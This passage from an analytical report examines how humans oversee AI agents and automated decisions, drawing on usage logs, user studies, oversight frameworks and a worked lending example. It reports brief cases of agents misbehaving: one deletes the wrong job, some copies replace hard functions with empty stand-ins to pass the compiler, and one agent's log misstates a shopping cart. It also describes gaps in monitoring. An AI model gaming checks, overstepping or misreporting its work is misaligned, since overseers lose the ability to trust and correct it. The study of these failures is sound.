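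The draft did not go so far as to treat a confirmed decision as evidence of a bad review, and the review in its store-card example confirms the original decision. But companies like measures that are easy to count, such as reversal rates. A lender that wanted to look responsive could refuse more people at first, then reverse the refusal for anyone who complained. Its reversal rate would be high, but the people who accepted their refusals would go without credit.

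A company could also face pressure to avoid reversals, because each one creates a written record that its first decision was wrong, and a manager may not want those records to accumulate. A target for reversals or a limit on them would be hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on steering reviewers.

An auditor could learn more by having a second reviewer reassess a random sample of contested cases without knowing how the first reviewer decided them. The auditor should also sample refusals that nobody contested. In the example, 28 of the 370 uncontested refusals are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about seven or eight errors that the complaints process could not have found.

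### When a later review comes too late, or never comes

A review cannot undo some kinds of harm. By the time a reviewer finds that a tenant always paid the rent, the landlord may have let the apartment to someone else. An employer that takes the full 45 days may already have filled the job. The draft gave people their strongest claim to a review when the harm was severe and irreversible, which is also when a late correction helps least. The requirement to put the outcome on hold was therefore essential, but it applied only "where possible". In the comment published by Contestability, Thornhill likewise asked for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending.

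People also have to know that there is something to contest. Under Colorado's Act, a covered company must notify a person within 30 days of an adverse decision. But if a lender concludes that its officers' independent work keeps the software outside the Act, it will not send that notice, and the applicant may never learn that a score existed. The applicant then loses the chance of a second review because the lender was confident in the one its officers did. Someone who never saw a job advertisement because software filtered them out has even less reason to suspect that a decision was made.

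Other errors affect no one who is likely to complain. If a pricing model overcharges everyone in a neighborhood by $3 a month, hardly anyone will fill in a form over it, though the total may be large. The bias in the University of Washington résumé experiment is also unlikely to draw complaints. A reviewer who reopened one rejected candidate's file would find a reasonable choice between equally qualified candidates and uphold the decision.

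## What changes when the system is an agent

The laws compared earlier grade human involvement in a single decision about a person, such as a refusal, a hire or a lease. An AI agent reaches that decision through many smaller steps. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring software with an agent. For each application, the agent reads the form, requests a credit report, matches debts to accounts, emails the applicant for a missing payslip, works out their income and writes a memo recommending what to do. This takes 200 actions. At action 40, the agent matches the repaid debt to the wrong account and records it as unpaid. Much of the remaining work relies on that record, and the loan officer receives a memo recommending refusal.

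### What the conditions apply to

Colorado's privacy rules would probably treat the refusal as human-involved, because the officer can reject the memo and thinks hard about it. But no human looked at action 40, the debt match that caused the refusal. If that match counts as a decision in its own right, it was solely automated. The Court of Justice of the EU reasoned similarly about SCHUFA's credit scores, which it treated as decisions when lenders drew strongly on them. It is unclear how far back through an agent's work a court would carry that reasoning. Treating all 200 actions as decisions would make little sense, because most of them only open a file or run a search. Some of the most harmful things an agent can do, such as deleting a database, are not decisions about a person, so for those the legal conditions can only serve as a model.

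The primary evidence changes too. For a credit score it is the application, while for an agent's action it includes the instruction the agent received and the state of whatever it is about to change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A user told the agent to cancel their job on a computing cluster. The agent looked through the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That command would have looked normal on an approval prompt. The user would have had to check who owned the job to see the problem.

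An agent also chooses which evidence to collect. If it never asks for the letter confirming that the applicant repaid the debt, the letter will not be in the file the officer opens.

A credit score has no effect until the lender acts on it, so the officer can review it in time. An agent's actions take effect while it works, so by the time the officer reads the memo, the agent has already emailed the applicant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to assess agents while they work, because reviewing outputs does not reliably reveal errors and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. Some developers already do this. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found four kinds of oversight among people who use software agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the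 result, which is the kind the laws mostly deal with.

| Condition | For one credit score | For an agent taking 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Change the refusal | Block an action, stop the agent, or undo what it has done |
| Primary evidence | The application | The application, and a record of what the agent opened, skipped and changed |
| Judgment before output | Decide before seeing the score | Decide how to do the task before seeing the agent's plan |
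| Competence | Lending and credit scores | Also the databases, code and other tools the agent uses |
| Time | Enough to read one file | Enough to follow 200 actions, at the moments when the agent takes them |

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each of the 200 actions has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Each action then has a 0.25% chance of being wrong and getting past the reviewer. For a single decision, that would be one missed error in 400. But the chance that at least one error gets through in the whole task is

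1 − (1 − 0.0025)²⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

In general, for n actions with error rate p and catch rate c, it is 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

| Actions | Error rate per action | No review | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 99% | 92% | 39% |

A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors in a 1,000-action task leaves the same risk of a missed error as one who catches half of them in a 200-action task. To keep that risk below 5% in the 200-action task, the reviewer would have to catch about 95% of the errors, or the agent would have to make a tenth as many errors.

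Reviewing every action is also slow. At 30 seconds per action, one application takes 100 minutes. The agent makes one error per application on average and the reviewer catches half of them, so the reviewer spends an average of 200 minutes for each error caught. An officer who handled 25 applications a day would need almost 42 hours to review them. Spending five seconds per action would cut this to about seven hours, but the reviewer would presumably catch fewer errors.

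At this error rate, a reviewer's catch rate must be 199 times its false-override rate to break even, compared with 11.5 times for the lender's old software. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors could wrongly block no more than 0.25% of correct actions before doing more harm than good, if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. With agents they often aren't, because an agent can usually try another way when a reviewer wrongly blocks a command, whereas a deleted database may be gone for good.

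The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in the loan example a mistake at action 40 makes many of the later actions wrong too. Suppose the 200 actions form ten blocks of 20, and each block has a 0.5% chance of being entirely wrong. The average error rate is the same, but without review the chance of any error in an application falls from 63% to about 5%. When an error occurs, at least 20 actions are wrong. The reviewer has 20 chances to notice, but may miss them all for the same reason, since each action is consistent with the one before it.

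Reviewers' misses may not be independent either. If a second reviewer also catches half the errors, and the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the 39% risk falls to 22%. If both miss the same errors, it stays at 39%. Some errors, however, do no lasting harm because the agent runs into an error message or a failed test and corrects itself.

### What usage logs show

Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise Claude Code. The figures come from logs, which record what users clicked but not whether the agent was right.

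According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

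Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. An interruption also doesn't always mean the user has caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

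Among agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex tasks. A Claude model made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. The model classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, so people who notice an agent's mistakes have more chances to correct them than one might infer from the 200-action calculation.

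Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions direct the user's attention only to choices about which the model is uncertain, so an agent that has confidently matched a debt to the wrong account will not ask about it.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that a rate this high suggests many people click without reading. The rate alone can't establish that, since a perfect reviewer in the 200-action example would approve 99.5% of actions.

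Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval. People may think harder about a plan because it covers the whole task in one document, but they can also reject a good plan because they have changed their minds. Other figures are clearer signs of impatience with prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

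### What experiments with known errors show

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and the testers knew it was a study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

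At a catch rate of 13.6%, the chance of an error getting through the 200-action task would be 58%, only slightly lower than the 63% with no review. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. But the commands were more obvious than a wrongly matched debt.

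Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with auto mode, in which another AI model checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The company had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default for most subscribers. It also didn't report the testers' false-override rate, meaning how often they refused safe commands.

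Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in ordinary work by the company's employees.

The experiment also gives a rough test of whether the testers' misses were independent of auto mode's. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. If the misses had been independent, they would have refused about 16. Adding these testers to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

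*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested when people should step in. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and some neither. The table gives the share of tasks that ended correctly.

| Task | No involvement | Corrected actions | Edited the plan | Both |
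|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (good plan, often a bad choice of itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the agent's plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. Participants who saw the problem during execution could not add a step, so they could not complete the task even though they had authority over every action. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people who supervised the execution had a chance to fix this, and most of them missed the mismatch.

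People's edits also made plans worse on average in all three tasks where the original was good, much as reviewers of single decisions overturn correct outputs. Participants were poor at telling which plans needed editing. Among those who had to accept the plans as written, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its success rates are out of date. Today's agents probably produce fewer flawed plans, so there would be more good plans that users' edits could make worse.

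The coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* helps explain why people miss errors even when they check. Its 36 participants fixed 28 of 71 planted defects that the supplied tests did not reveal. In 65 of the 71 cases, they made at least one check beyond those tests, but in 23 cases these checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own code. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

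In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect through a check tied to the task's requirements, but in five of these they didn't realize what the evidence meant. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Participants who rated themselves advanced in the programming language fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the results suggest that supervising an agent takes more than knowing how to use the tool, which is the only competence California's test requires.

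A visible failure seemed to make people more careful briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a reviewer's catch rate depends on what the agent did a few minutes earlier, which is another way the independence assumption can fail.

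### A million lines in 11 days

Some agents produce more work than anyone could read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and 11 days later Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, merged a change that added just over a million lines. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours to read it, or a year of full-time work.

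Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the old, but relied mainly on other checks. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. It was written in a third language, so it worked on both versions. The Rust compiler rejected code that broke its rules and at one point reported about 16,000 errors. At least two other copies of Claude looked for bugs in each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

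Sumner focused mainly on the process. For example, when told to get the code to compile, some copies of Claude replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours. Because skipped tests can't fail, Sumner also confirmed before merging that the tests were running.

The rewrite fixed 128 bugs from the old version and introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and broke), all since fixed. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check that Rust removes from the released program, so the feature worked for developers but broke for users. Someone comparing the two versions line by line might easily have approved it. Nobody knows how many errors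 remain, so we can't calculate a catch rate from the 19 regressions. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

Code translation is unusually well suited to testing because the old program defines the right answer. A lender's agent has no such reference, so tests can check that it adds up an applicant's income correctly but not whether refusing the loan was right. Even in programming, tests cover only what someone thought to include. Dhanorkar found developers treating test results as guarantees of correct code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the planted defects passed the supplied tests, which participants knew covered only basic functions.

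### Relying on the agent's own account

People who can't follow every action an agent takes often read its summary instead, which is another output of the system they are supposed to check. A loan officer who reads only the agent's memo is in the same position as one who reads only a score, except that the memo gives reasons and looks more like evidence.

A summary can be accurate and still mislead by leaving something out. If the lender's agent could not open a bank statement and did not say so in its memo, the officer reading the memo would see nothing wrong.

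More detailed reports don't necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using a Microsoft agent that browses the web. In the first, the agent's log recorded adding three items to a food order, and the participant read and believed it, but the shopping cart contained only two. In another task, participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of them noticed.

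The second study compared ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. One participant noted that only the list showed what the agent had been unable to find. The tasks differed between the displays, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look tidy without showing whether each step worked.

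For the third study, the researchers built the requirements list into a new display with links to the full log and screenshots. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much in a study this size. They rejected wrong answers about 40 seconds faster. When they accepted a wrong answer, however, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The new display showed a green check mark for each requirement the agent had met, but the researchers added these based on the agent's log, so errors in the log led to wrong check marks.

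Anthropic designed auto mode to avoid this problem. The model that checks each action receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to judge a dangerous action safe. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, which could contain hidden instructions from an attacker. When Anthropic included both, the model was worse at detecting when the agent had overstepped. But without this information, the model can't check whether the agent found a job number in a list or made it up.

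A human reviewer can look that up. Just as the participant with the food order needed to open the cart, the loan officer needs to see the lender's record of the repaid debt. The agent's memo may cite that record, but the officer should open the record separately, because the agent could have cited the wrong account.

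## Which oversight tiers the evidence supports for agents

A lender can't have someone open the original record behind each of an agent's 200 actions, so it has to choose which actions to check this way. Engineers graded how work is divided between people and machines long before AI agents existed, and several newer schemes do the same for agents. Most of them set out who acts and who approves, but contain much less about whether the approver would notice a mistake.

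### From ten levels of automation to five user roles

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the best-known early scheme, ten levels of automation for people operating undersea robots remotely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents, traces the later scales back to theirs.

At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, and finally recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. It always tells the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9, while at level 10 it ignores the human.

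Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens later pointed out that one system can operate at different levels of automation for different functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The lender's agent, for example, matches debts at a very high level of automation but only recommends a refusal, which is level 4.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a scheme for today's agents around the role of the user.

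| Role | What the user does | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Everything |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over |
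| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or proposes something consequential | Can allow or refuse |
| Observer | Reads the activity logs | Has only an emergency off-switch |

They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, so a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. They also warn that approvers may rubber-stamp requests, and that an agent may not reliably recognize which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

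Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it alone on a set of tasks, then add human help in stages until it passed a chosen success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs, not whether a person can catch its mistakes. An agent that succeeds in 95% of tasks alone could qualify for the level at which a person only observes, even if it deleted databases in some of the other 5%.

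### Singapore's four levels

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, draws on that scheme but has four levels of human involvement. The human approves every action, works with the agent, approves only critical steps, or observes the agent, perhaps with an audit afterwards.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and allows users to add their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. To check that oversight still works, companies should track how often reviewers reject or change actions and how quickly they respond. IMDA says a low override rate "may signal rubber-stamping". To confirm that, a company would need to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

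The framework includes an example from Dayos, a company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | The agent, with the requester confirming the result and a reviewer auditing a sample every two weeks |
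| 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem, and an engineer must approve the fix |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | People only |

None of the laws compared earlier requires a company to assess whether a human can realistically do the review, though that is a good question to ask. Mistakes in the lowest tier are also easier to spot than mistakes in lending usually are, because someone whose password still doesn't work will notice immediately. But the example includes only savings on licenses, not error rates.

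OCBC, a Singapore bank, gives its agent less freedom. The agent reads tax returns and company reports and drafts a memo on how a private-banking client became wealthy, but it can't make decisions. People check its work after it has assessed the documents and again at the end. The earlier check comes at about the point where the lender's agent went wrong.

### The UK regulator's single threshold

According to the law firm Knights, the UK ICO's draft guidance applies the rules on automated decisions when a system makes a decision about someone, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved. The ICO has no graded levels for agents.

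In a January 2026 report, the ICO predicted that AI agents would lead to more automated decisions and said organizations remain responsible for complying with data protection law. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report also recommends that when an agent merely contributes to a significant decision, the people affected get much the same safeguards as UK law requires for automated decisions. The ICO also described systems that nobody can monitor or stop as poorly implemented, which makes the power to stop an agent a basic precaution, whatever the grade of human involvement.

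Most of the detail is still to come. The ICO consulted on the draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and at the end of May it announced plans for separate guidance on agents. It then invited evidence on agents until 20 November to inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The topics of its 30 questions include tamper-evident logs and agent identities (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). A week before the deadline, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

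### Where no legal grade fits

Colorado's three grades match some of these levels better than others.

| What the human does | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | IMDA | Nearest Colorado grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the decision with the system's help | Levels 2–4 | Operator | Approves every action | Human-involved |
| Shares the planning and the work | No equivalent | Collaborator, consultant | Collaborates | Human-involved, for decisions the human actually considers |
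| Approves selected actions | Level 5 | Approver | Approves critical steps | Human-involved or human-reviewed, depending on how much the human considers |
| Has a limited time to veto | Level 6 | No equivalent | No equivalent | Unclear |
| Watches and can stop the agent | No equivalent | Observer | Observes | No good fit |
| Checks a sample afterwards | No equivalent | No equivalent | Observes, with later audits | No good fit |
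| Does nothing | Level 10 | No equivalent | No equivalent | Solely automated |

Suppose an employee watches a dashboard while an agent changes hundreds of loan repayments, and can halt the agent at any time. Like the manager who sees only monthly refusal rates, the employee provides oversight without considering any one borrower's case. Under Colorado's rules, the changes are therefore neither solely automated nor human-involved, and they would count as human-reviewed only on a loose reading of "review". Under the EU guidelines, they would probably still be solely automated.

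Sampling is even harder to classify. If an auditor reads 5% of the agent's letters a week after it sent them, no human checked any of the letters before they went out, and no human ever checks the other 95%. But the audit could lead the lender to fix a fault that would have affected thousands of later letters.

With a veto window, the agent might tell an officer that it will send an account to a debt collector at five o'clock unless the officer objects. If the officer doesn't respond, they may have read the file and agreed, or they may have been on vacation. The law's focus on consideration helps here, because the lender would need some evidence that the officer looked at the file.

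The law has good reason to give companies little credit for monitoring and sampling, since neither does much for the first borrower whose case goes wrong. A lender still needs both because they can limit the damage from a fault that repeats.

### The case for enforceable grades

The legal grades have consequences that the schemes for agents lack. Feng and colleagues call their account descriptive, and IMDA's framework is guidance, but Colorado's attorney general can demand a company's written assessment of how humans take part in its profiling. A lender can't escape the law by choosing a different scheme, so it makes sense for it to base its oversight tiers on definitions it already has to meet.

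The grades also push a company to make someone responsible. If an agent wrongly recommends sending a borrower to collections and an officer agrees, the borrower's lawyer can ask what the officer read and why they agreed. The lawyer can't do this if nobody had the job of deciding. The ICO's Richard Nevinson made the general point that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

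Critics can reply that companies often misjudge their own grade. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated hiring decisions. According to an article published by Chambers, a legal directory, these employers didn't realize this. In its May 2026 draft impact assessment, the ICO also mentioned evidence of inconsistent human involvement.

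Naming a person doesn't guarantee accountability either. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) questions the assumption, now common in US policy, that accountability holds as long as a person reviews the output. The reviewer may do nothing more than absorb liability.

Defenders of the grades can reasonably answer the first criticism by pointing out that the ICO could tell employers they were wrong only because it had a definition to compare them with. But a regulator can enforce a requirement that reviewers have authority and access to evidence without learning whether they find errors.

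### The case that oversight gives false comfort

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, thinks policies requiring human oversight are flawed even when agencies comply with them. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. It also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because nominal human oversight makes the algorithms look safe. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility, and frontline workers can be blamed instead. In an earlier op-ed, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green applied the criticism to "even 'meaningful' human involvement".

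Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification. If the algorithm isn't trustworthy enough for the decision, adding a human wouldn't make using it acceptable.

The results for agents so far support this view. Approval prompts were widely used before Anthropic published its experiment, in which 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Under Green's rule, the developer would have needed such a test before relying on the prompts.

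Proof is expensive, though, and a small lender may have too few cases to produce it. Proof also goes out of date. Feng and colleagues would require developers to renew an agent's certificate whenever its tools or environment changed, and a test of the agent's human reviewers could expire for the same reason.

Another reply is that weak oversight can still be better than none. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and rarely blocks safe ones prevents some harm. If a company may keep only oversight that passes a test, it might dismiss the reviewer and keep the agent. Green would answer that a failed test counts against using the algorithm. That works for a government office that can go back to deciding by hand, but a private company would need a law or a strict internal rule to make it stop using the agent.

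A reasonable compromise is to require more evidence that oversight works when an agent's actions could do more harm. A company hardly needs to run a trial before letting an agent open a file. But if it relies on an officer to stop wrongful referrals to debt collectors, it should know how many of them the officer stops.

### The case for following the risk estimate

Under both of those positions, a company decides in advance where people are needed. A system can also estimate the risk of each case and send the riskiest ones to human reviewers. Reviewers then see more errors per hour, which helps because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

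The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

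*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection and workload figures come from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

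| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | n/a |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI support did not raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial therefore met its aim but didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

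The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but the first two rows add up to about 8.0 per 1,000 with AI and 6.8 without. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two years. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The expert panel took the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

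At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results support limiting the second reader to riskier cases but don't show that removing the first is safe. The trial also introduced the routing and the marks on the images together, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from each.

The main objection to routing is that it directs people away from errors the system can't detect. In the Norwegian study that describes the scoring rule, the newer version of the AI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figure stayed at about 45%, so more than half of them would have gone to a single reader. Some were probably invisible at the time, but the upgrade mainly improved scores for cancers that people were already finding.

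In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and the AI served as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high enough AI score sent a mammogram to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design keeps the radiologists' initial readings independent of the AI but does not reduce the number of readings they do.

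A lender that uses a risk score to decide which cases to check should also check a random sample of the low-risk cases. The score should preferably be based on something other than the agent's own confidence, which doesn't help identify the mistakes the agent is confident about.

### An illustration: an agent for hardship requests

The following lender and its figures are invented. The lender's agent handles 2,000 hardship requests a month from borrowers who, for example, have lost a job and can't make the next payment. The agent reads documents, drafts letters, moves payment dates and refers accounts to collections. It can't refuse a request, so any it can't grant within its limits go to an officer.

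| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the lender undo it? | Monthly volume | Can a person spot the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a document | A wrong figure affects later steps | Yes, until someone acts on it | 12,000 | Yes, by opening the document |
| Draft a letter | The borrower misses a payment or a deadline | Only before sending | 4,000 | Usually, by checking the account |
| Move a payment date | Late fees or an overdraft | Usually, if the lender acts quickly | 1,500 | Yes, by comparing the request with the account |
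| Refer an account to collections | Distress, extra costs and a damaged credit record | Only partly | 60 | Sometimes only by calling the borrower |

These answers lead to four tiers, each with its own test.

| Action | Tier | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Read a document | The agent acts, and a person checks a random sample | Error rate in the sample, and the checker's catch rate on planted misreadings |
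| Draft a letter | Software sends risky drafts to a person, plus a random sample of the rest | Share of planted faulty letters stopped before they go out |
| Move a payment date | The agent acts within fixed limits, and a person monitors it and can stop it | Number of wrong changes before the person stops a simulated fault |
| Refer an account to collections | An officer decides after reading the evidence | Catch rate on planted wrong referrals, and false-override rate on correct ones |

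The lender checks 300 documents a month. If it finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. But a 1% error rate across 12,000 documents would still mean 120 misread documents. The sample mainly shows how well the agent works overall, so a serious decision should not rest on the agent's reading alone.

Suppose 120 of the lender's 4,000 draft letters contain a serious mistake. Software that checks the drafts flags 400, including 96 of the faulty ones, and the reviewer corrects 72 of those. Together they catch 60% of the faulty drafts, even though the reviewer corrects 75% of the ones they see. The 3,600 unflagged drafts still contain 24 faulty ones. A random sample of 200 unflagged drafts would include only one or two faulty ones on average, so the lender would have to combine several months of samples to learn what the software misses.

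**Payment dates.** The software never lets the agent bring a payment forward or delay it by more than 30 days. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's framework, similarly caps the total that its payroll agent can pay out. To test the monitor, the lender runs a drill in a copy of the system, where one date change in ten is applied to the wrong account. At 75 changes a day, a monitor who takes two days to notice lets through about 15 wrong changes. If the lender's target is five wrong changes, the monitor needs better alerts.

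The lender applies the full legal concept of human involvement only to collections referrals. The officer has 30 minutes per case, opens the borrower's documents, and records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The evidence that this order improves decisions is mixed, but it lets the lender measure how often the agent changes the officer's mind. The officer can also call the borrower, because new information was the most promising source of good overrides in the lending studies. The lender then notifies the borrower and waits 14 days before making the referral, so the borrower has time to send proof of a payment.

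If 5% of the agent's recommended referrals are wrong, the officers have three real errors a month to find. The lender plants three more each month, so it takes ten months to collect results on 30 planted errors. If the officers catch 24 of the 30, their measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. Planting errors also doubles the number of wrong referrals, which may keep the officers more alert than usual, and they can't reach an invented borrower by phone.

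If the officers catch only nine of the 30, the lender should stop relying on them to prevent wrongful referrals. It could give them better evidence or more time and test them again. Green's argument suggests that the agent should not recommend referrals until the officers pass.

None of the four tiers relies on someone clicking "allow" on every action. At two minutes each, checking all the documents, letters and date changes would take about 583 hours a month. Checking only the samples and flagged letters takes about 30 hours, plus the monitor's time, and the referrals take another 30 hours.

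### Where evidence from single decisions may not carry over

Most of the studies behind these tiers gave a person one case and one output. A planted wrong referral tests whether the officer can spot a bad conclusion in a finished file, but not whether anyone would notice a misread payslip 30 steps earlier or a letter the agent never requested. The lender should plant some errors at the start of the agent's work and see whether anyone catches them before the end.

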